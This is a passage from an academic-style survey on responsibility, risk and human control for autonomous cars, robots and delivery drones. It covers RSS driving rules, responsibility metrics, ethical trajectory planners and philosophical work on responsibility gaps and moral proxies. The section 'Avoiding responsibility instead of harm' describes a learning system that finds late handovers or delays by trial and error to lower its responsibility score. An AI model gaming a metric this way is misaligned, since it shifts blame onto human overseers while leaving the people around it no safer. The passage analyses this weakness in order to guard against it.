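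Douer and Meyer claim only that meaningful human control requires *some* causal responsibility, not that influence equals control. A share of 0 is therefore a warning, but a high share doesn't by itself prove that the human has control. Even this weaker claim is doubtful in the lifeguard's case. They could reply that an average over future cases should include those in which the machine fails, which would put a capable overseer's share above 0, but it would be only slightly above. If the autopilot makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 landings it recommends, and the overseer catches every error and otherwise follows its advice, her share is about 0.01. The best possible overseer would score only about 0.01 higher than a useless one, because the formula gives saving a child no more weight than returning a parcel needlessly.

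A designer can get a more useful figure by looking at the failures separately. During training, the company could plant errors among the recommendations and count how many the overseer stops, and how many sound landings she stops by mistake. If she catches 45 of 50 planted errors and approves nearly all the sound landings, she has real control over those failures, however small her share is on a normal day.

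## Robots that plan with responsibility and risk

An overseer who catches 45 of 50 planted errors still misses five, and some dangers, such as a child running under a descending drone, arise too quickly for her to catch. Some engineers therefore want people to exercise control beforehand, by writing their requirements into the calculations that select a machine's movements. The best argument for this is that people can settle the requirements when they have time to think, apply them to every machine of the same type, and sometimes prove that a machine meets them, whereas nobody can prove anything comparable about an overseer's judgement. Most of the work so far concerns cars and mobile robots.

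### Responsibility-sensitive safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who all worked at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of driving rules called responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. They aim to guarantee that a self-driving car never causes a crash. They don't try to guarantee that it is never in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape a neighbour who swerves into it.

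They argue that test driving cannot provide this guarantee. Human driving causes a death about once in a million hours, and they expect the public to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator that is accurate for one way of driving may fail to reproduce how people react to another.

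RSS instead puts into mathematics the legal duty to take reasonable care. It has five rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when you move in front of them.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the smallest safe gap between two cars. They suppose that the front car brakes hard and that the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be long enough to prevent a collision even then:

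*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the least braking it must then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the smallest safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it responds, reaching 21 m/s, and then needs 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The rear car must therefore stay at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m behind, or about two seconds' driving.

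If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car must make the "proper response" defined in RSS. It may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than *B*. Similar formulas cover sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that cars never collide if they start at a safe distance and always respond properly, so there would be no crashes if every road user complied. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the method to cars with human drivers, using a system that brakes preventively, and its guarantee also assumes that everyone complies.

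Under RSS, a car is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response. If nothing blocked the view, at least one of the cars involved must have failed to respond properly, and investigators with a record of speeds and distances could work out which. But RSS does not specify whether the owner, the manufacturer or a person in the driving seat is accountable for the car's failure.

Blocked views are harder to deal with. A car that allowed for every possible hidden vehicle could never pull out of a side street, so RSS lets the planner ignore situations that count as unreasonable, such as a hidden car going far too fast. Relying on such assumptions can lead to a crash for which nobody is clearly responsible, a responsibility gap that has nothing to do with machine learning. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary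 vehicle, which the following car then hits. The following car was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leader broke the rules but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether the leader can be blamed.

RSS also lets the planner assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out. If RSS were applied to the drone, a regulator would have to decide whether a child under a parasol is a reasonable possibility. If so, the drone must not land near a parasol. Otherwise it may land there, and under RSS it would not be responsible for the injury if a child were hurt. The regulator could consider the 10% probability of a hazard when deciding, but the drone would not use it.

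### Removing other people's options

RSS also counts every departure from the proper response as a fault, even one that helps someone. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) instead base responsibility on a robot's effect on other people. By their measure, a robot is causally responsible for a pedestrian's path to the degree that it removes her safe options.

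The program first divides the pedestrian's possible accelerations into small blocks by strength and direction. It simulates each block over a short period, rejects any that could lead to a collision, and adds up the size of the rest. It then repeats the calculation as if the robot had made its *move de rigueur*, the move that the norms of the situation lead people to expect. With *V* as the total size of her safe options,

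score = (*V* if expected move − *V* if actual move) / *V* if expected move

and the program limits the result to between −1 and 1. If the pedestrian would have had 80 units of safe options and the robot leaves her 20, its score is 60/80 = 0.75. If it moves aside and leaves her 100, its score is −0.25. George and colleagues call a positive score assertive and a negative one courteous. A score of 1 means that the robot has left her no safe option.

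In the opening example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path and scores 0.3, while the pedestrian, who slows down for it, scores −0.1. Twelve case studies follow, in which the expected move is to keep the same speed and direction. An agent that accelerates towards another from behind scores 0.5, because the one in front can no longer slow down safely. Where two paths cross, slowing down can be the assertive choice. One agent scores 0.1 for slowing down, because it stays in the other's way for longer, and −0.2 for speeding up. Two agents that accelerate past each other score 0.2 and 0.1 even though their paths never cross. Walls raise the scores, because an agent in a corridor has fewer options to begin with.

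The score does not depend on what the affected person does, so a pedestrian's quick reactions do not improve the robot's score. It also covers near misses, which a definition that requires an injury would leave out.

The measure fails when two agents block the same options. In the last case study, two agents close in on a third that stands between them and has no safe move left. Each scores 0 because the other would have hit the third anyway. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by replacing the moves of a whole group at once. In one simulation, a robot crosses a crowd and hits several pedestrians. Its individual score for one of them is 0 because another pedestrian blocks the same options, but the robot and that other pedestrian have a positive score as a group. An algorithm then ranks the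 agents, placing those that restrict someone directly above those whose influence depends on what others are doing. For each person affected, there are up to 127 groups to check with eight agents and more than 500 million with thirty.

A deeper problem is that any agent that makes its expected move scores 0. If robots are expected to keep going straight, a robot that drives straight at a pedestrian scores 0, even if she has to jump out of its way.

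Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, simulated an encounter of this kind, with a robot and a human starting 20 metres apart and each heading for the other's starting point. When the robot held its course, the human did all the avoiding, but the usual measures, such as speed, clearance and time to collision, didn't reliably show this. Wenzel and Probst therefore credit each party with the share of the conflict it removes by changing its movement. If only the human gives way, the robot gets 0 and the human gets 1. If both give way, each gets 0.5. A high score is good because it means the party took responsibility for avoiding a collision.

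George and colleagues could get a similar result by making "give way" the expected move. They compare three expectations for a head-on encounter between one agent and a pair: that everyone yields, that everyone holds their course, and that everyone moves left. The same movements are courteous or assertive depending on which move is expected. The researchers call designing acceptable expected moves an open challenge, and want the people affected to take part in the design.

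### Planners that distribute risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, account for how badly people would be hurt, which a count of safe options does not show. They calculate a risk for every road user the car has detected. Risk is again probability times harm, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated harm from American crash records, using the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle. They deliberately left out age and gender.

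The planner generates many possible paths and calculates everyone's risk on each. It sets aside any path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk*, unless no other path is available. It then chooses the path with the lowest total cost for risk, travel time and comfort, and plans again a moment later. If no acceptable path exists, it ignores time and comfort and considers only risk. The cost of risk is

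*J* = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − *w*₁ × responsibility discount

Minimising average risk is a utilitarian principle. The average difference in risk between pairs of road users represents the principle of equal treatment. The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, represents the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, reduces the influence of this greatest harm.

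The discount makes a person's risk count for less if they are responsible for it. They might be responsible because they broke a traffic rule, are driving a heavy vehicle, or were better placed to avoid the collision. Each road user has a responsibility *r* from 0 to just under 1, which the planner multiplies by their risk. As published by Geisslinger and colleagues, the discount is the sum of these products. With five road users, each person's risk has a weight of one fifth in the average, so an *r* of 0.3 would more than cancel it. Together, the two terms would then favour putting that person in danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this, and dividing the sum by the number of road users would do so.

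Suppose a car overtaking a cyclist can either pass close to the cyclist or leave more room and move towards an oncoming car. The risks below are invented and are given in thousandths.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Leave more room | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

A planner that minimises only average risk passes close to the cyclist. With equal weights on average risk and the difference in risk, passing close scores 8.3 and leaving more room scores 4.3, so the planner picks the lower score and leaves more room. It does so whenever the weight on the difference is more than one seventh of the weight on average risk.

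Equality can also make people worse off without benefiting anyone. If one path gives the three people risks of 0, 1 and 5 and another gives each of them a risk of 5, the costs with equal weights are 5.3 and 5.0. On these two terms, the planner takes the second path, although it puts two people at greater risk and leaves the third person's risk unchanged.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the hundred highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated accidents, these two planners caused similar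 harm to other road users as a whole, though there were few accidents to compare. Because the simulated traffic did not react to the car, the researchers left out the responsibility discount, so the simulations did not test it.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) soon responded to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, one objection in the debate was that some of the principles were taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. In the cyclist example, for instance, lowering total risk conflicts with equality.

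Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, the manoeuvre may seem safe based on the car's sensor data even though the other driver doesn't expect it. Their planner therefore estimates how well others can predict the car, and minimises the average of the car's risk and theirs. In 683 simulated scenarios, the car's risk was 7.5–8.7% higher than when the planner considered only that risk, and the risk to each of the others was 8.4–22.3% lower. Minimising only the others' risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in so much danger. The other vehicles again followed fixed paths, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain their drivers were about the car, so the percentages may not hold in real traffic.

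*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that, instead of using weights, ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order. This avoids having to decide how much a cyclist's safety is worth relative to a passenger's, but a strict ranking puts even a tiny reduction in a higher-ranked cyclist's risk ahead of a large reduction in the passenger's.

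### Avoiding responsibility instead of harm

A machine can sometimes reduce its own responsibility without making anyone safer, for example by passing the decision to a person at the last moment. The 40.4 m gap is safe for a car that responds in half a second. If the car hands control to its driver just as the vehicle in front brakes, and she needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the same formula requires 73.4 m. She takes over 33 m too close and may get the blame for the crash. A drone could similarly circle over a doubtful lawn and wait until its battery is nearly flat, when aborting is also dangerous, before asking the overseer to decide.

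Nobody has to program such behaviour. A learning algorithm may find late handovers by trial and error if it is rewarded for a low responsibility score and the score ignores how the situation arose. George and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this weakness, since it starts from the present state. If a drone has descended so far that it will hit a child whatever it does, it scores 0, because its expected move would also hit the child.

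Designers can prevent some of this by requiring a car to keep the 73.4 m gap whenever it might hand over control, and by scoring a drone on its whole approach to the garden.

A machine may also allow a serious harm for which it is not responsible to avoid a minor harm for which it would be responsible. Suppose a child runs into the road too close for a car to stop, but the car could miss her by swerving and scraping the car in the next lane. RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre only if it keeps to the proper response towards everyone else, and this swerve would violate the proper response towards the other car. Under the rules, the car is not responsible if it brakes and hits the child, but it is responsible for the scrape if it swerves.

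Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include this restriction because without it, a car could avoid one crash by causing another, perhaps a worse one, and they could no longer prove that the rules prevent collisions. That is a good reason to forbid swerving into a cyclist, but a poor reason to hit a child rather than damage a car door. RSS cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not compare harms.

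Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does compare them, but its responsibility discount gives the same child's risk less weight if she broke a traffic rule by running out. The researchers hope the discount will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars knowing that the cars will stop. A small child is unlikely to respond to that incentive, and because the planner ignores age, it cannot distinguish her from an adult who is taking advantage of the cars. The researchers admit a similar difficulty with someone who runs into the road to escape a pursuer.

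Averaging can also hide harm to one person. Suppose a robot in a crowd can give nine people slightly more room, scoring −0.1 for each, by removing most of a tenth person's options, which scores 0.8. The average is −0.01, so a robot that minimises the average would choose this over leaving everyone as they were, which scores 0. A rule that minimises the highest score would protect the tenth person.

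None of these researchers proposes a machine that only minimises its responsibility. RSS sets limits on a separate planner, George and colleagues suggest adding their score to planners that already consider safety, and Geisslinger and colleagues keep *r* below 1 so that everyone's risk always counts. The objection does show that the order of priorities matters. A planner should reduce harm first and use responsibility to choose between options that are about equally safe, much as Beckers ranks the chance of an outcome above the chance of causing it.

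### Who sets the numbers

In each design, someone has to make the moral choices before the machine moves. In RSS, these choices are in the assumptions. If a regulator sets the assumed maximum braking of the vehicle in front at 6 m/s² instead of 8, the gap in the example shrinks from 40.4 m to 32.0 m. More cars fit on the road, but a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency may be hit from behind. Assuming that the vehicle in front could stop instantly would increase the gap to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) likewise treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

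Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to come from a consensus among all road users, but also want to let individual users choose. These aims conflict. Geisslinger and colleagues themselves note that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, and the cyclist has no say in a passenger's settings. Tolksdorf and colleagues say the balancing currently falls mainly on the designer.

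People who set the numbers have control only if they can roughly predict the effects and change the numbers when the results are bad. RSS makes the effects easy to predict. A regulator can use simple arithmetic to work out how each braking assumption changes the following distance, and because the rules apply to any planner, she need not understand the neural network that drives the car. The effects of weights are much harder to predict. Few people would guess that the car's treatment of the cyclist changes when the weight on equality passes one seventh, and the threshold would be different on another road. George and colleagues found that the best move for one robot in a crowd varied greatly depending on whether it minimised its average, highest or lowest score. A committee could agree on equal weights with little idea of the behaviour they would produce. It would need to see that behaviour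 in many simulated cases, and revise the weights after real ones.

A maximum acceptable risk is easier to understand. Suppose the drone's regulator sets it at 0.01 and the company estimates the harm of landing on a child at 0.5. A 10% chance that a child is hidden at the landing site gives a risk of 0.05, which is above the limit, so the autopilot returns to the depot without proposing the landing. This protects the child better than a hurried overseer would, provided that the company includes the hidden child in the calculation. A planner that counts only the people it has detected would put her risk at zero. The regulator controls such landings if she receives the accident reports and can change the limit. The overseer should be held less responsible, because he never sees such a proposal. The child's parents have some control only if they had a say in setting the limit, including whose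 attitude to risk it should reflect.

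## The view that the problem is risk, not blame

A limit on risk can protect the child before the drone lands, whereas blame comes too late to help her. Some philosophers conclude that the debate about responsibility gaps has been about the wrong problem. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue as follows:

1. Some harms that autonomous machines cause are blameless, so nothing is missing if people blame nobody for them.
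2. Where blame is appropriate, it is indirect, and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.
3. So there are no responsibility gaps.
4. People should build autonomous machines so that the risk they pose is morally acceptable.
5. A machine that poses more risk than that has a *control gap*, and this is the real problem.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, defend these steps at greater length. In support of the first, they point out that people too readily infer from a terrible outcome that someone must be to blame. A person may have a justification, as when she breaks a promise to a friend because her mother needs urgent care. She may have an excuse, such as coercion. Or she may be exempt, as young children are, because she cannot yet respond to moral reasons well enough. A machine is exempt for the same reason. Sparrow argues that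 a soldier who bombed surrendering troops would face a war crimes charge, so something is wrong if nobody is held responsible when a machine does it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine is less like a soldier than like a young child, whom nobody would charge.

Like the drunk driver, a person can be indirectly to blame for harm, even when someone or something else did it. Someone who sabotages another person's car may be to blame for the crash. If a factory's safety officers neglect to install a safeguard and a machine injures a worker, the machine's operators have an excuse but the safety officers do not. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the same point against the worry that companies could use machines to escape blame. A company that sends out a drone for that purpose is indirectly to blame for what the drone does.

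They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is self-contradictory. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, but nobody can rightly blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so blaming someone must be possible. The two halves of the definition therefore cannot both be true.

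This argument proves less than it seems to, because defenders of gaps can use a definition that contains no contradiction. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich says there is a gap when nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject this definition because it compares machines with adults, but their objection shows at most that such cases are harmless, not that they never occur.

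### What defenders of responsibility gaps can reply

The best reply is a case in which a machine is far too dangerous but everyone who made or approved it has an excuse. Suppose the drone's heat-sensing camera develops a fault that appears only after two years of wear, the engineers ran every test known at the time, and the regulator approved the drone in good faith. No one was careless, even though no one would have knowingly accepted the risk. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) lists a similar case among the standard examples, a self-driving car that makes errors its developers could not reasonably have predicted. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can call the resulting injury blameless, but they also hold that a machine's control gap is always due to a failure by the people who made or approved it, and such a failure is hard to find here.

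Defenders can add that blame is only part of what may be missing. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap. The first is a culpability gap, the kind that Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny. A moral accountability gap arises when an individual who relied on a machine cannot explain its output to others, and a public accountability gap arises when an official cannot explain it to the people affected. An active responsibility gap arises when developers or users do not know their duties to others, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. Even if the drone company is plainly to blame for the injury, the overseer may be unable to tell the child's parents why the autopilot chose that spot. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims of such harms can make sense of what happened to them, and gives an important role to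 reactive attitudes such as resentment.

Veluwenkamp has since moved some way towards these critics. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), he proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones: "epistemic responsibility gaps", in which it is hard to identify who is to blame, and "control misalignments". Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies gaps for the opposite reason, holding that AI creates an abundance of responsibility.

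The denial is convincing for the drone with the 10% hazard, because the company accepted a known risk. It is too strong as a claim about every possible machine. But Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's positive proposal does not depend on the denial, since a machine can be too dangerous whether or not anyone is to blame.

### The control gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say an agent has a control gap if its actual control over what it causes falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An autopilot lacks this ability, but engineers can build it to imitate moral control, for instance by making it keep away from children.

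On this view, how much control is enough depends on risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk, even if he gets home safely. A sober, careful driver who is dazzled by the sun may cause a worse accident, but the risk she posed was acceptable. The standard can be stricter for machines, because people may forgive a common human weakness but not accept a similar flaw in a machine. So a machine is not acceptable merely because it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

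The people who design, make and regulate machines have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a *duty of moral control*, a second-order duty to make sure that other duties can be met. A drone company must avoid injuring children, so it must also make sure its drones can avoid them. It fails in this duty as soon as it flies a drone with a control gap, even if there are no children on the lawns.

There are four ways to close the gap. One is to make the machine a full moral agent, which may work for a badly run company but not for a drone. Another is meaningful human control, which lets people correct the machine's decisions. Engineers can also add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage, and society can restrict where and how people use the machine. With the limit of 0.01 from the earlier example, and invented figures for each remedy, the last three might compare like this:

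| Remedy | Chance of landing on a child | Harm if it does | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Overseer gets a camera that finds 80% of hidden children | 2% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Guards around the propellers | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Landings only on fenced pads | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 |

All three bring the risk within the limit, but only the camera gives the overseer more control over a landing. Propeller guards reduce how much control the drone needs. A company can therefore close a control gap without giving anyone more control, and the child may be just as safe. For the same reason, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are unimpressed by the philosopher Christian List's proposal to allow machines in high-stakes settings only if they or their legal representatives can be held responsible. A legal representative gives the parents someone to hold responsible but does not make the drone safer.

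The weak point is the phrase "morally acceptable". Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain it partly through blame: if nobody is to blame for an accident, the risk was acceptable. But a driver with undiagnosed epilepsy is blameless when she has a seizure at the wheel, even though nobody would accept the risk she posed if they knew of it. The worn camera is a similar case. Acceptable risk therefore needs a standard that doesn't depend on blame, and reasonable people have different attitudes to risk.

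### Whose attitude to risk a machine should have

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls a machine a *moral proxy* when it decides on behalf of a human. Most autonomous machines do this as long as they cannot be responsible themselves. The *moral proxy problem* is that it is often unclear which human the machine is deciding for. It may stand in for a "low-level" agent, such as the owner of a self-driving car or the kind of person who used to make the decision, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who decides how thousands of machines will behave.

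The answer matters because of how people treat risk. The standard theory of rational choice tells an agent to maximise expected utility, which is the utility *u* of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability *p* and added up:

EU = Σ *p*(*x*) *u*(*x*)

Someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300 is *risk-averse* about money, since the gamble pays £150 on average. The theory can explain this preference if each extra pound matters less than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of the amount in pounds, the certain £100 has a utility of 10, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 17.3, or about 8.7.

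This explanation fails when each unit matters equally, as lives do. In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral centre sends the team to the second, where the expected number saved is 1.5 rather than 1. Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, even after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. The case for the first is even stronger if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the expected number saved at the second, 1.02, is still higher than 1.

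She calls this *pure* risk aversion, because it is a dislike of risk itself and does not depend on valuing the third life less than the first. Some theories of rational choice allow it. In Lara Buchak's, a gamble between a good and a bad outcome is worth

*u*(bad) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(good) − *u*(bad)]

where *p* is the chance of the good outcome and the function *r* expresses the agent's attitude to risk. For a cautious agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the second accident is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, which is less than the certain 1. Engineers usually leave no room for such attitudes. They specify what a machine should achieve in an objective function and build the machine to maximise its expected value, which makes it risk-neutral about its goals.

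### One rescue and a hundred

Now suppose that a regulator must set one rule for all rescue centres, covering a hundred such pairs of accidents with independent outcomes. Always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. The binomial formula gives the chance that the second rule saves fewer people than the first for any number of pairs.

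| Pairs of accidents | Saved by the cautious rule | Expected number saved by the risky rule | Chance that the risky rule saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 2% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

In a single case, caution reduces the risk of saving nobody. Over a hundred cases, the risky rule's successes and failures average out, so the cautious rule saves about fifty fewer lives while protecting against almost no risk. Thoma concludes that a high-level agent who controls enough of these decisions should make the machines risk-neutral.

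She gets the same result for a risk that a machine imposes on others. A self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it kills him. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills the two passengers of a car coming up behind. The expected deaths are 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes, but Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying in the lane kills about 300 people. Changing lanes kills about 200, with only a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

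Thoma's argument assumes that outcomes are independent, which may not be true of a fleet. Rescue centres that run the same software will all make the same mistake. If the true chance of saving three people is 30% when the program's estimate is 50%, always going to the second accident saves only 90 people on average. The chance that it does worse than the cautious rule is about 78%, and this rises with more repetitions. A regulator therefore need not be cautious about independent bad luck, but still has good reason to be cautious about errors that the whole fleet shares, for instance by introducing the drones in one town first.

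### The dilemma and who answers for it

Designers cannot satisfy both perspectives. If they build machines that choose as a thoughtful individual would, the total outcome will almost certainly be worse, but if they aim for the best total outcome, individual machines will make choices their users would reasonably reject.

In some cases the conflict disappears. Each owner of a self-driving car might choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer everyone's car to be considerate, so they would have reason to accept a mandatory considerate setting. This reasoning doesn't apply to the rescue centre or the lane change, because each machine's choice there has the same possible outcomes whatever the other machines do. A risk-averse user therefore gains nothing in her own case from a risk-neutral rule.

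Thoma considers several ways to build low-level proxies. Users could choose their own risk settings. Designers could survey the public and program in typical judgements. MIT's Moral Machine website, which Thoma discusses in a shorter essay, similarly collected responses to crash dilemmas between 2016 and 2020. Designers who do not know a user's attitude to risk could instead adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

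The argument for individual settings is that the state and technology companies should stay neutral where reasonable people disagree. This works well for risks that users take themselves, such as how much risk an artificial trader takes with their savings, but not for the lane change, because the car owner has no right to gamble with the pedestrian's life. Neutrality between reasonable attitudes to risk would have to include the pedestrian's attitude too. A cautious user may not protect the pedestrian either, since a driver who stays in the lane to avoid killing two people exposes him to a 0.3% chance of death that he would otherwise not face.

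High-level proxies fit the facts better, since designers do make thousands of decisions at once. The arrangement also reduces the role of luck. If two people use identical cars in the same way and only one meets a stumbling pedestrian, it seems unfair to hold her alone responsible. But the arrangement gives governments and companies control over choices that individuals used to make, and users have to live with decisions they would not have made. Thoma notes that people close to a machine may feel responsible for what it does, which is a considerable burden if they have no control over it. The drone's overseer, who watches the accident on her screen, is in this position.

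Each option also affects who can fairly be held responsible. If designers make cars risk-averse because users want them that way, and more people die in total as a result, it seems unfair to hold the designers responsible for the total. It also seems unfair to blame a local authority if the risk-neutral rescue centre it uses saves nobody when it could have saved one person for certain. Thoma therefore doubts the popular view that designers and users simply share responsibility for what a machine does.

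She acknowledges that answering one question may not answer the other. For example, designers might try to follow users' values without giving users any settings to change. The machine would then be a low-level proxy, but most of the responsibility would stay with the designers. Responsibility can also be divided by decision, so that designers answer for the rule and users answer for choosing to rely on it.

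### Answering for the decision to delegate

Porter (2021) develops an account of this kind in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. Someone who delegates a task gives up control over how it is done. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting no longer chooses the room, but she still has to answer for the arrangements. Porter argues that the same is true of *principals*, her term for people who delegate to machines. Harm caused by the machine is attributable to them as if they had acted personally, even if they neither foresaw it nor could have stopped it. Their lack of control during the task is no defence, because giving up control is part of delegating.

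She finds principals at three levels. Developers set the machine's limits and goals, regulators approve it for a purpose, and a user or organisation starts it on a particular task. The principals are responsible because they authorise the machine to act in a person's place. Merely starting something is not enough, since someone who arranges a cricket match does not have to answer for a fielder knocked out by the ball.

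Whether they are also to blame is a further question. On Porter's account, principals escape blame for an unforeseen harm only if they meet three conditions:

- they were not negligent;
- their assessment of the risk took account of moral values, such as how fairly it was distributed;
- the purpose of delegating justified imposing the risk.

The last condition is unusually strict. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta's self-driving car is taking her to the supermarket when a child runs out from behind parked cars. Striped shadows delay the sensors, the prompt for Jacinta to take over comes too late, and the car injures the child. She wasn't obviously careless, but by this test she is blameworthy, because a shopping trip is morally neutral and convenience or delight in a new gadget does not justify the risk. Using a drone to carry urgent medicine to a remote village would probably meet the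 condition, while using one to carry garden ornaments would not.

This test is too strict if the machine is safer than the alternative. Suppose Jacinta would have been twice as likely to hit the child if she had driven herself. She halved the child's risk by delegating, so it would be odd to blame her for that. Porter points out that a machine imposes a different kind of risk, because it can fail in new ways that people have less control over. That is a reason to demand better evidence of safety, but it hardly makes a smaller risk worse than a larger one. The test is more plausible when applied to the risk a machine adds, such as the extra risk of delivering by drone instead of by van.

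Porter has a good answer to the dispute about gaps. If the developers of the medical drone meet all three conditions, nobody is to blame for an accident, but they still have to answer for it. She writes, "Gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility." Her account also gives the overseer some protection. The company, which decided to let the drones choose landing spots, is a principal. An overseer with eight seconds and an abort button did not make that decision, although she may have to answer for her own approval.

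Gong (2025) proposes a similar rule for cases in which nobody seems responsible. Responsibility should go primarily to people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. This rule would primarily hold the company's owners responsible, rather than its overseers. A charity that flew badly tested drones for no gain would not meet the second condition, but Porter would still hold it responsible.

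### Depending on other people's decisions

Douglas and colleagues focus on the person exposed to the risk, who has so far appeared only as a possible victim. They define an *ethical risk* of an AI system as the possibility that someone connected with it will fail in an ethical responsibility to someone else. A person is at ethical risk if she depends on someone else's decisions about the system and that person's failure could wrong or harm her. She can be wronged without being harmed, as when a reckless driver misses her.

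Like the nuclear safety model described earlier, their account asks who decides, who benefits and who is exposed. They adapt four relationships from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, which apply to the drone as follows:

| Relationship | Who holds which role | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | One party decides; another benefits and is exposed | The company decides how to land in a customer's garden |
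| Guarantor | One party decides and is exposed; another benefits | The company promises to pay for any damage to a customer's property |
| Negative externality | One party decides and benefits; another is exposed | The company flies over a neighbour's child |
| Adjudicatory | One party decides, another benefits and a third is exposed | The regulator permits the flights over the neighbour's child |

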